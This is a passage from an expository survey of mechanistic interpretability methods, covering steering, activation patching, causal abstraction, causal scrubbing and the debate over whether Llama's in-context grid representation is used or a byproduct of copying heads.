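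Steering tests whether a direction can control the output. If adding a direction reliably produces a behavior, something later in the network responds to that direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models' personas, uses steering instead of ablation partly because redundant copies can hide the effect of removing a direction but do not cancel the effect of adding one. However, strong steering may move the activations far from any value they have on ordinary text, and the network may then respond in ways that have little to do with its usual computation.

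Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured this difference for a published feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on names the model knows nothing about. They asked the model about unfamiliar films, songs, cities and basketball players. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature's value directly at a single token. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error, and a value beyond that range raised it by 12 points.

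Che and Li propose swapping natural values between matched inputs instead. Copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name tests whether the value is enough to produce the behavior. The opposite swap tests whether the behavior depends on that value. They express each effect as a fraction of the natural difference in behavior between the two kinds of question.

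| Representation | Difference reproduced by installing the value | Difference eliminated by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Known–unknown direction in Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction in Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Singular–plural features in Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |

The 147 singular–plural features in a very small language model show that tests can give strong evidence both that features can produce a behavior and that the behavior depends on them. The direction in Llama is nearly enough to make the model decline to answer, but removing it at that token makes little difference, perhaps because other components compensate. Evidence that a direction can produce a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the behavior depends on it.

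### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used blocking and patching to test an algorithm that they could write down in advance. They trained transformers to find a digit of a number N in base B. The position D says which digit to report, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are:

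1. B^D = 16¹ = 16
2. N / B^D = 255 / 16 ≈ 15.94
3. rounding down gives 15
4. 15 mod 16 = 15

The answer is 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. For D = 2, the same steps give 256, about 0.996, 0 and 0, and the model writes the final 0 as 00.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starting points, using numbers N from 0 to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from training, so they had learned the task. The formula suggested a natural guess about how they did it.

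The quantities also appeared in roughly the places and order that the guessed formula suggests. In these transformers, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The test prompts gave N, then B, then D, so the token for D was the only place before the output where the network could combine all three numbers. Linear probes there recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 after the first layer, and both the exact and the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96 two layers later. The final answer was most decodable at the output, near the end of the network, with an R² of 0.94.

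A linear regression on N, B and D did much worse, with an R² of 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so simple correlations with the inputs don't fully explain the probes' accuracy. But the same probes also worked on networks with random, untrained weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained transformer mixes its inputs in many arbitrary ways, and a linear readout can apparently approximate the quotient fairly well from that mixture. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D, but never more than about a third of it for the quotients.

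Darade and Thorat next blocked attention from the output positions to the D position at chosen layers and left all other attention unchanged. They number the layers from 0 to 9.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

The output depends most on information from the D position in layer 1, when that position has been through only one layer. It depends very little on that position in layers 4 to 9, although the quotients remain decodable there. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model finishes computing a quotient before the output uses it. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the probes could already decode B^D perfectly, and the quotients quite well, after layer 0. Blocking shows in which layers the output uses information from the D position,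 but doesn't identify that information.

Darade and Thorat ran each network on a second prompt, the donor, and recorded what the attention heads could read at the D position. They then reran the original prompt but gave the output positions the donor's version of this information in every layer. The donor differed from the original in just one of N, B or D.

In the example above, suppose the D position sends the rounded quotient to the output. A donor with N = 100 would then send 6, since 100 / 16 = 6.25, and the network should answer 06. A donor with B = 10 would send 25. The output positions could still get the original base from the B tokens, so they would compute 25 mod 16 and answer 09. If the D position sends only D, neither donor should change the answer. The last column of the table gives the rates Darade and Thorat found across their test prompts.

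| Change in the donor | Rounded quotient in the donor | Answer if the output reads the quotient | Answer if it reads only D | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 6 | 06 | 15 | 100% kept the original answer |
| B = 10 | 25 | 09 | 15 | 100% kept the original answer |
| D = 2 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 99.84% gave the donor's answer |

The quotients are present at the D position, but the output does not depend on them there. The same is true of B^D, since a donor with a different base would have had a different power whenever D was above zero. Patching layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in D, produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time. This means that much of the information about D passes through that layer and some passes through others.

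Darade and Thorat suggest that sharing weights may cause a network to calculate quotients that it doesn't send on. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that help to form the answer at the output may also run at the D position, where their results go unused.

The patching results are also consistent with a different algorithm. The network could compute all the base-16 digits of 255 at the B tokens, before it reaches D, and then use D only to select one. This would require moving information about N to the B tokens. To look for connections that do this, Darade and Thorat worked backward from the output, blocking one connection between positions at a time and keeping those whose loss lowered accuracy by more than a small threshold. Networks restricted to the connections they kept, about a fifth of the candidates counted layer by layer, still answered 93.40%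 of test prompts correctly. In these reduced networks, information about N, B and D took mostly separate routes and was combined only at the output. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. When they repeated the search with other thresholds, they found a connection from N to B in only 3 of 27 searches.

Darade and Thorat do not claim that the networks never use the formula. They traced what reaches the output positions but not how those positions turn it into an answer, so the division, rounding and remainder could all happen there. The patching tested one route, from D to the output, and rules out a version of the algorithm in which the D position calculates an intermediate result and passes it on. The reduced circuit is sufficient for most of the task, but the search does not prove that it is the smallest or only such circuit. The task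 is also a toy, with a thousand numbers and 29 bases, and high accuracy within that range doesn't show that the networks learned a general method.

### Removing the entropy axis in Pythia-410M

An ordinary language model has no such formula to test, but it can still show a suggestive shape. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked for a direction that tracks how uncertain a model is about the next token. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions,

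H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and one bit when it is split evenly between two tokens. The direction came from the value vectors, which are the vectors W_V x that attention heads move between positions. Agarwal and colleagues took the first principal component of these vectors and called it the entropy axis.

They then gave models a short list of words labeled positive or negative, followed by a new word to label. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how uncertain an ideal observer would be after each number of examples. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers, the average position along the axis shifted fairly steadily as the number of examples grew from zero to eight. Shuffling the labels largely removed this movement. These results are consistent with the model updating its beliefs by moving along the axis,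 but they don't establish that it does.

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues ablated the entropy axis in the value vectors at layer 12 or layer 23 and, for comparison, a random direction. Removing the entropy axis reduced the correlation between position on the axis and the model's entropy from 0.27–0.32 to nearly zero, while removing a random direction changed it by only about 0.01. But the model's agreement with the ideal Bayesian observer changed only modestly in both cases, and removing the entropy axis was not consistently worse than removing a random direction.

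They also removed the axis from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23 in the same run. The correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's average error against the ideal observer and its correlation with that observer each changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions from the same layers slightly improved both measures.

The fall in correlation mainly confirms that the edit worked as intended, and is little evidence of how the model works. Agarwal and colleagues measured the correlation along the axis they had removed, so it was bound to fall, and removing a direction at right angles to that axis was bound to leave it almost unchanged. The informative result is that the behavior survived, but even this is limited evidence because Pythia-410M was not very good at the task to begin with. Its predictions missed the ideal entropy by 0.44 bits on average, the second-largest error among the five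 models in the comparison.

Someone who thinks the geometry matters can reply that the edit left other copies of the information in place. Removing a direction from one layer's value vectors changes what attention moves in that layer, but it doesn't change the residual stream from which the model computed those vectors, so later layers can still read the uncertainty from the stream. Agarwal and colleagues explain the single-layer results similarly, suggesting that the model probably spreads information about uncertainty over several dimensions and layers.

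They treat the five-layer experiment as more decisive, and conclude that the axis reflects the inference but does not carry it out. The experiment makes it unlikely that the model's updating depends on this axis alone. But it removed only one direction from each of five layers and left the other 19 layers unchanged. Jiang's networks sometimes kept working without one direction while depending on dozens of others that held the same information. Training a new entropy probe on the activations after the edit would show how much information about entropy remained.

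Darade and Thorat's negative results are easier to interpret because they also showed that their intervention could change the output. Patching the D position had no effect when the donor differed in N or B, but it changed almost every answer when the donor differed in D. In Pythia-410M, no version of the edit had a large effect on behavior, so it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't use the axis or has a backup for it.

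## The case for matching every step of the algorithm

If removing the entropy axis from Pythia-410M had ruined its predictions, that would have shown that the model depends on the axis, but not whether it combines evidence in the way Bayes' theorem requires. Some researchers think how the model combines evidence matters most. In their view, an algorithm is a set of steps that affect one another in definite ways, and a network runs the algorithm only if its internal states affect one another in the same ways.

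Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) turn this view into a general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that an ablation experiment compares only two conditions, with a concept intact and with it erased, so it can show whether a network uses the concept but not how. They are also cautious about steering, because it can work through an activation that has the same value for every input. Such an activation carries no information about the input, so it cannot be a quantity the network calculates from the input.

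### An algorithm as a graph of variables

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple system correctly describes a complicated one. Researchers write the algorithm as a graph in which each node is a variable with a rule for calculating its value from the variables that feed into it. The network is also such a graph, with a huge number of numerical variables. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, so a certain pattern of activations might translate to "the running total is 9".

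An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that the map can translate,

τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

The researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state (left), or translate first and then make the matching change to the algorithm (right). Both orders must give the same output and the same values for the internal variables.

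Researchers don't know in advance which activations represent a running total of 9, so they let the network produce them. They run it on a source input for which the total would be 9, copy the relevant activations, and put them into a run on another input, the base. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which researchers specify the variable they are targeting and use the algorithm to predict the output beforehand.

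### Adding three numbers

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers. One algorithm computes S = x + y and then S + z. Another computes T = y + z and then x + T. Both always give the correct sum, so we cannot tell them apart from the network's ordinary answers.

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), with output 6, and the source input be (4, 5, 9), with output 18. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons holds S. In the source run S is 4 + 5 = 9, so copying those neurons' activations into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons hold T instead, the copied value is 5 + 9 = 14, and the output should be 1 + 14 = 15. An output of 12 therefore favors S over T.

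But a single swap can be misleading. Neurons that hold only z would also produce 12, since 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. A second source input, (4, 5, 8), distinguishes this case from the others.

| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| S = x + y | 12 | 12 |
| T = y + z | 15 | 14 |
| z only | 12 | 11 |
| x and y, stored separately | 12 | 12 |
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

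If the researcher always swaps the whole group, no choice of source will distinguish the first row from the fourth. The researcher would have to look for a part of the group that carries only x. Swapping that part would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, this proportion equals ordinary accuracy.

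The number of possible swaps grows quickly. In hierarchical equality, a standard test case, the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With only three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each of the two checks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to run this algorithm, and verified by computer that the network matched the algorithm under every swap.

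### Training a rotation to find the map

Trained networks do not come with labels showing where they represent each variable of an algorithm. Early studies matched each variable to its own group of neurons, but a variable may instead lie along directions that involve many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q" to show how matching variables to groups of neurons can miss an algorithm.

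The network writes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to get the values of two neurons, and answers "true" if those values add up to more than 1.8. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If that neuron held p, the first input, the copy would have made both inputs true and the answer "true".

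The failure comes from the choice of axes. If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back by 20°, its coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the sum of 1.88 makes the answer "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Let R be a rotation matrix and P a matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. The swapped vector is

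h* = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The researcher runs the rest of the network on h*, compares its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the search to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. In the first layer, the algorithm that checks both pairs reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the best match to whole groups of neurons reached only 0.73. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the computation to the final step, stayed near chance, which is 0.5. This comparison provides evidence about which algorithm the network runs, which correct answers alone could not do because both algorithms solve the task perfectly.

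One of the same study's two reasons for caution comes from networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The search never beat chance in small random networks, but it began to find rotations that produced the desired outputs when the hidden layers were far larger than the input. A high score in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence than the same score in a narrow one.

The other came from BERT, an early language model, which had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in one word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". An algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain "not", scored 1.00. But a second rotation split the supposed implication variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT was storing "taxi" and "car" separately at that point, like the x and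 y in the fourth row of the table. The same check on the equality network found no such split.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They told it to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task. One checks the price against one bound, another checks it against both, a third compares it with the midpoint of the range, and the last stores the range as a single unit.

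A swap can separate these. Suppose the base price is $3 with bounds of $2 and $6, and the source price is $7 with bounds of $5 and $9, so the normal answer is yes for both. Each price is above its lower bound, so swapping in the source's result for that check should leave the base answer at yes. Swapping in the source's midpoint of $7 should change the answer to no, because $3 is $4 away from that midpoint and the base range extends only $2 on either side of its own.

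For the two algorithms that check bounds, swap accuracy reached or exceeded the model's ordinary accuracy of 0.85. For the other two, it peaked at about 0.72, compared with roughly 0.60 for a random rotation. This is good evidence that the model compares the price with the bounds, but it doesn't establish how, since the algorithms treat each check as a single step. The two successful algorithms are compatible, because the one with a single check leaves the other check to its last step. An algorithm can therefore pass while describing only part of what happens.

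### Replacing whatever should not matter

An interchange intervention changes a variable to test whether the output changes as predicted. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the experimenter instead makes every replacement that should not hurt performance if a hypothesis is true, then measures how well the network still performs.

Suppose the hypothesis about the adding network is that one group of neurons holds x + y, a second holds z, and the rest are irrelevant. For the input (1, 2, 3), the experimenter can replace the first group's activations with those from (0, 3, 7), where x + y is also 3, and the second group's with those from (8, 6, 3), where z is also 3. The remaining neurons can take their activations from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 6. If the first group holds y + z instead, it will now hold 10 rather than 5, and the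 answer will probably be wrong.

In a deeper network, the procedure starts at the output and works back toward the input, making new replacements at each step. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The team had identified three attention heads that pass information to the output and had a hypothesis about what each one checks. On a scale where the intact network scores 100% and random labels score 0%, the score was 88% when the hypothesis also explained how two of the heads get their information, 84% when it explained the third head instead, and 72% when it explained all three. The test exposed more of the hypothesis's errors as the hypothesis became more specific.

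A second experiment concerned induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, they favor B when A appears again. Anthropic had already found that removing these heads made models worse at learning from context. Redwood Research tested the usual simple account of how the heads work in a two-layer transformer, using text where repetition is likely to help. The simple account recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the team let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use some first-layer information that the simple account leaves out.

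These results are the best empirical argument for testing the steps. Ablation had shown that induction heads matter, and researchers had a plausible explanation of what they do, but the simple version of that explanation accounted for about a third of the performance in this model.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that a hypothesis may pass even if it leaves out something important. For example, a network may have a second mechanism that suppresses the first. If the test data contain only cases where the first mechanism gives the right answer, scrubbing out the second can improve performance and make an incomplete hypothesis look complete. One team member later said they were confused about how to interpret the scores.

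### Checking inside as well as at the output

Interchange-intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing evaluate a hypothesis by the network's output. The definition of causal abstraction requires internal variables to agree too, but the usual score does not measure whether they do. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that cover both the output and the internal variables.

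They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. A function α translates activations into the algorithm's values, much as a probe does, and a function γ turns those values back into activations that the rest of the network can process. Each of four conditions must then hold for at least a proportion 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error the researcher will accept.

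| | One step at a time | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values agree | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| Output survives replacement | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

For the adding network and the input (1, 2, 3), prefix equivalence requires α to recover the sum 3 from the activations after the first step. For prefix replaceability, the researcher computes the 3 separately, uses γ to write it into the network, and checks that the later layers still produce 6. The single-step conditions start from the network's own state just before the step, so the algorithm's earlier mistakes do not affect them.

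We need the conditions in the right-hand column because small errors accumulate. If an algorithm has ten steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on as many as half of them. Palumbo and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of a network trained on modular addition gave evidence for something like the two conditions in the left-hand column, but none for those in the right-hand column. They ran the missing tests and found that the analysis held up.

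They also studied a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. In their interpretation, the first block breaks the formula into clauses and the second tries the possible assignments. Trying them all is feasible for a network of that size because five variables have only 32 assignments. This interpretation also satisfied the axioms.

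### Does implementation also require representation?

All these tests depend on a claim about what it means to run an algorithm. Philosophers once proposed that a physical system implements a program if its successive states can be paired with the program's. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such pairings are so easy to find that almost any physical system would implement almost any program.

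Geiger, Harding and Icard reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a program determines both the states it passes through and what would have happened if a variable had taken another value. If the running total is changed in a system that runs the loop from 1 to 100, the system must respond as the loop would. They conclude that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, possibly after a translation, such as a rotation, that divides the system into different variables. On this view, an effect from one direction is not enough, because it covers only one of the many possible changes for which the algorithm determines a result.

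A rival tradition holds that a state must stand for something before a system can compute with it. In Jerry Fodor's phrase, there is "no computation without representation". By one common standard, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that a state's place in the causal structure will often satisfy all three conditions. In the equality algorithm, for instance, the variable for the second pair carries information about whether that pair matches, and it affects the answer. If someone sets the variable to the wrong value, the answer will be wrong in the expected way.

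They also describe a case where the two views conflict. In this case, a circuit computes the final answer to the equality task directly from all four objects and separately records whether the first pair matches. It has no component that checks the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two internal values agree, so a translation can define a variable for whether the second pair matches. Under that translation, the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm, but some simple changes to the algorithm correspond to rewriting the rules for both of the circuit's internal variables at once.

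Many people would deny that this circuit really checks each pair. Someone who requires representation can explain why, since no state of the circuit stands for the second result. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm but concede that saying so may explain little. A good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of faces by the step-by-step method, the child should manage pairs of arrows too, provided they can tell up from down, whereas a contrived translation gives no reason to expect this.

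Proofs show that if any translation between network and algorithm is allowed, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. Researchers therefore usually allow only simple translations, such as rotations. They judge these to be more natural for neural networks, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the restriction.

### The need for a candidate

All of these methods require the researcher to propose an algorithm before testing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the approach "what-then-where", because the researcher decides what to look for and then searches for where it is. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that this limits interchange tests to tasks for which someone can write out a complete algorithm. Writing one is easy for adding numbers or checking a price, but nobody has one for writing a good summary.

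Even with a candidate algorithm, the search can be large. For Alpaca, the rotation at each location was a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million numbers to train, and Wu and colleagues searched only seven of the model's 32 layers. They warn that the search may fail to find a match that exists. If Alpaca had used a method other than the four they tested, all four might have scored low, with little indication of what to try next.

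Candidates have to come from somewhere, and the geometry of activations is one source, as it was in the line-breaking study.

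## Can a simpler mechanism produce the same picture?

A picture of a model's representations can suggest one algorithm when a different process produced it. The best-studied example is the grid of words that Park and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the model had inferred how the words were arranged and used this to predict the next word. A later replication traced the predictions to a well-known copying mechanism and proposed that the grid is a side effect of that mechanism.

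### The grid and the energy hypothesis

The model reads a random walk over sixteen unrelated words arranged on a 4×4 grid. Its score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbors on the grid. If the current word is "apple", its only neighbors are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.8.

To measure how well the activations match the grid, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

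E = Σ_ij A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighboring words have similar activations. In Llama-3.1-8B and four other models, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues took this timing as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions.

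They also proved a theorem that links low energy to the PCA picture. Suppose each word gets a single number, and let z⁽¹⁾ be the assignment with the lowest energy, z⁽²⁾ the lowest-energy assignment at right angles to z⁽¹⁾, and so on, all with length one. z⁽¹⁾ is trivial, because giving every word the same number makes the energy zero. Using z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as horizontal and vertical coordinates usually gives a good drawing of the graph. The theorem states that if a set of vectors has the lowest energy possible while keeping some minimum spread in several directions, its first two principal components are exactly z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾.

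This led to the hypothesis that the model runs an internal process of energy minimization as it searches for the right structure. The formal version is the weaker claim that the energy falls as the text gets longer. Any process that makes neighboring words more alike would have that effect. The theorem also proves only that minimizing the energy produces the grid picture, so finding the picture doesn't establish that anything minimized the energy.

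### Why the memorization baseline leaves copying open

Park and colleagues did consider whether the model simply repeats neighbors it has already seen. Their baseline assumes that the model answers perfectly once the current word has appeared in the text and fails completely before that. If each of l tokens is an independent draw from n words, the expected accuracy is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a grid of 25 words, this reaches 0.98 after 100 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster. A second version, which requires the word to have appeared twice, did not fit that curve either.

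The mismatch is evidence against a perfect copier that learns from one or two examples, but a real copying mechanism could need more repetitions or compete with the model's usual predictions about English text. The baseline also counts words rather than transitions between words, and a walk doesn't draw words independently. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which ran the grid task on other models, uses a more relevant reference point: when it becomes possible to copy a word that followed the current one earlier in the walk.

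The scoring rule makes copying hard to exclude. A model that has seen "apple bird" once can put all its probability on "bird" the next time it reads "apple" and get a perfect score, even if it knows nothing else about the grid. By the end of a 1,400-token walk, each step has appeared about 29 times in each direction on average, so the model has no missing connections to infer.

Park and colleagues found that the steep climb begins later for larger grids, and that the delay follows a power law. They compared this to percolation, in which random links between points eventually join most of them into one connected cluster, though they called the analogy loose. A copying mechanism would also need more text for a larger grid, because each word comes up less often.

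### Copying with an induction circuit

In a replication published in ICLR Blogposts, Arditi proposes that the model solves the task with an induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention head working in sequence.

1. At "bird", a previous-token head looks one position back and copies information about "apple" into the residual stream. The position now holds a record that "apple" came before it.
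2. At the later "apple", an induction head looks for positions with such a record. It finds "bird" and makes "bird" more likely as the next word.

If the text also contains "apple house", the induction head can attend to both successors and divide the probability between them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a circuit of this kind in a small transformer. Its predictions matched how often each word had followed the current one. In a random walk, each word is followed by one of its neighbors on the grid, so the circuit would give valid answers without representing the whole grid.

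Arditi looked for these heads using random sequences that repeat after 32 tokens. He ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama twice, first by how strongly they attended to the previous token, then by how strongly they attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier copy. He then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero during the grid task.

| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid in the PCA picture |
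|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.90 | present |
| top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | present |
| top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

Guessing at random among the sixteen words would score about 0.19. The ablations are good evidence that both kinds of head matter for the task, since removing the same number of other heads did little. Accuracy still improved with more text when the induction heads were removed, but leveled off when the previous-token heads were removed. This is probably because the remaining induction heads can do some of the copying, but only if another part of the model has recorded the order of the words.

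The third row matters most for the dispute. A model can have the grid and still do badly, so the grid is not enough for good performance. But the claim that the grid is a mere byproduct also predicts that a model can lose the grid and still do well, and none of these ablations produced such a model. Removing the previous-token heads can't show whether the copying circuit uses the grid, because both the grid and the circuit need those heads.

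### How mixing neighbors produces a map

Arditi also explains why previous-token heads would produce a grid. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbors. A previous-token head adds information about that neighbor to the representation of "apple". Averaging over many occurrences gives "apple" plus a blend of all its neighbors. The averages for two adjacent words then resemble each other because each contains part of the other word's representation.

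We can check this by hand on a ring of six words. Give each word its own direction, so that word 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), word 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Every pair of words then has a squared distance of 2, and nothing in the arrangement indicates a ring. Now add half of each neighbor's vector to every word:

- word 1 becomes (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, ½)
- word 2 becomes (½, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0)
- word 3 becomes (0, ½, 1, ½, 0, 0)
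- word 4 becomes (0, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0)

The squared distance from word 1 is now 1 to word 2, 2.5 to word 3 and 3 to word 4, so words farther apart around the ring are also farther apart in the space. After centering, the first two principal components place the six words at the corners of a regular hexagon, in the right order, and account for 90% of the variance. Before the mixing, any two components accounted for 40%.

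The 90% arises because mixing strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Suppose each word has a number, and mixing adds the average of its two neighbors' numbers to it. A pattern that rises and falls once around the ring becomes 1.5 times as large. One that rises and falls twice becomes half as large, and one that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears. There are two independent patterns of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third. Variance is proportional to the square of the size, so the five variances are in the ratio 2.25 : 2.25 : 0.25 : 0.25 : 0. The first two make up 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

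The patterns that go once around the ring are also z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾, the minimizers in the theorem. The Dirichlet energy falls from 24 to 12, even though the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of words stays the same. One step of averaging thus reproduces the fall in energy and the picture that the theorem predicts.

Arditi ran the same kind of calculation on the sixteen-word grid, using random vectors with 4,096 entries. PCA showed no structure in the original vectors but a clear grid after one round of mixing. The mixing account also fits the clusters he found in Llama's individual activations, where occurrences of a word were grouped by the word before.

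His model of the mixing is much simpler than Llama. It adds the previous word's vector unchanged, whereas an attention head first multiplies it by matrices that let only part of the information through. It also uses one round of mixing, while Llama has many heads and layers. It doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, given that previous-token heads work from the start of the text. More occurrences to average can't be the whole reason, because Park and colleagues averaged over the latest 50 tokens however long the text was.

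Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller theory in which averaging happens repeatedly. They assume that each layer combines four kinds of attention: to earlier copies of the same word, to its neighbors, to all words, and to the first token. These kinds account for over 70% of the attention connections they measured in Llama. As the text gets longer, the activations for each word settle toward a fixed vector, with an error proportional to 1/√k at position k. Over successive layers, averaging over neighbors suppresses patterns that vary sharply across the graph and leaves the smooth ones that appear as a grid under PCA.

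Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote the original study, and their newer paper revises its explanation. They argue that the averaging produces both the grid and the fall in energy. They reject falling energy as the fundamental cause of the grid, partly because an arrangement with zero energy is easy to find and the model doesn't produce it. In Llama, the total energy fell across the layers while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose, as they had predicted.

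The theory takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model comes to attend to neighbors. Induction heads could also do some of this averaging, since they attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. But removing the top 32 induction heads didn't eliminate the grid, so either the remaining induction heads do enough averaging to produce it, or the previous-token heads do most of the averaging directly.

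Yang and colleagues also replaced 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to random words. With enough text, the model stopped predicting such jumps. They attribute this to the suppression of sharp patterns. Copying would give a similar result if the model favors common successors, because each particular false jump is very rare.

### Tests of whether the model uses the grid

Even if previous-token heads create the grid by accident, later parts of the network could still use it. In a preliminary test of this, Park and colleagues took the activation at the last word of a walk and changed only its first few principal components to match the average for another word, the target. They then measured how much probability the model gave to the target's neighbors.

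| Change to the last word's activation | Grid | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| random vector | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| first two components set to the target's | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| first three components set to the target's | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The effect is large and shows that the model's output depends on something in these few dimensions. Park and colleagues call the test rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

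The ring of six words shows why copying could also explain the result. Replacing the two hexagon coordinates in word 1's mixed vector with those of word 4 gives exactly word 4's mixed vector. For any other target, the edited vector is closer to the target's mixed vector than to any other word's. An induction head that looks up the current word would then retrieve the target's successors. So the edit, which was meant to move a word on the map, may have made the circuit treat the target as the current word.

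*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the map instead of moving words around on it. Ransome ran the task ten times with the same words in the same places and found three dimensions that captured 93.3% of the variation among the components from those runs. Ablating these dimensions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while ablating three random dimensions gave 89.7%. Ransome concluded that the geometry is a significant part, but not all, of how the model solves the task.

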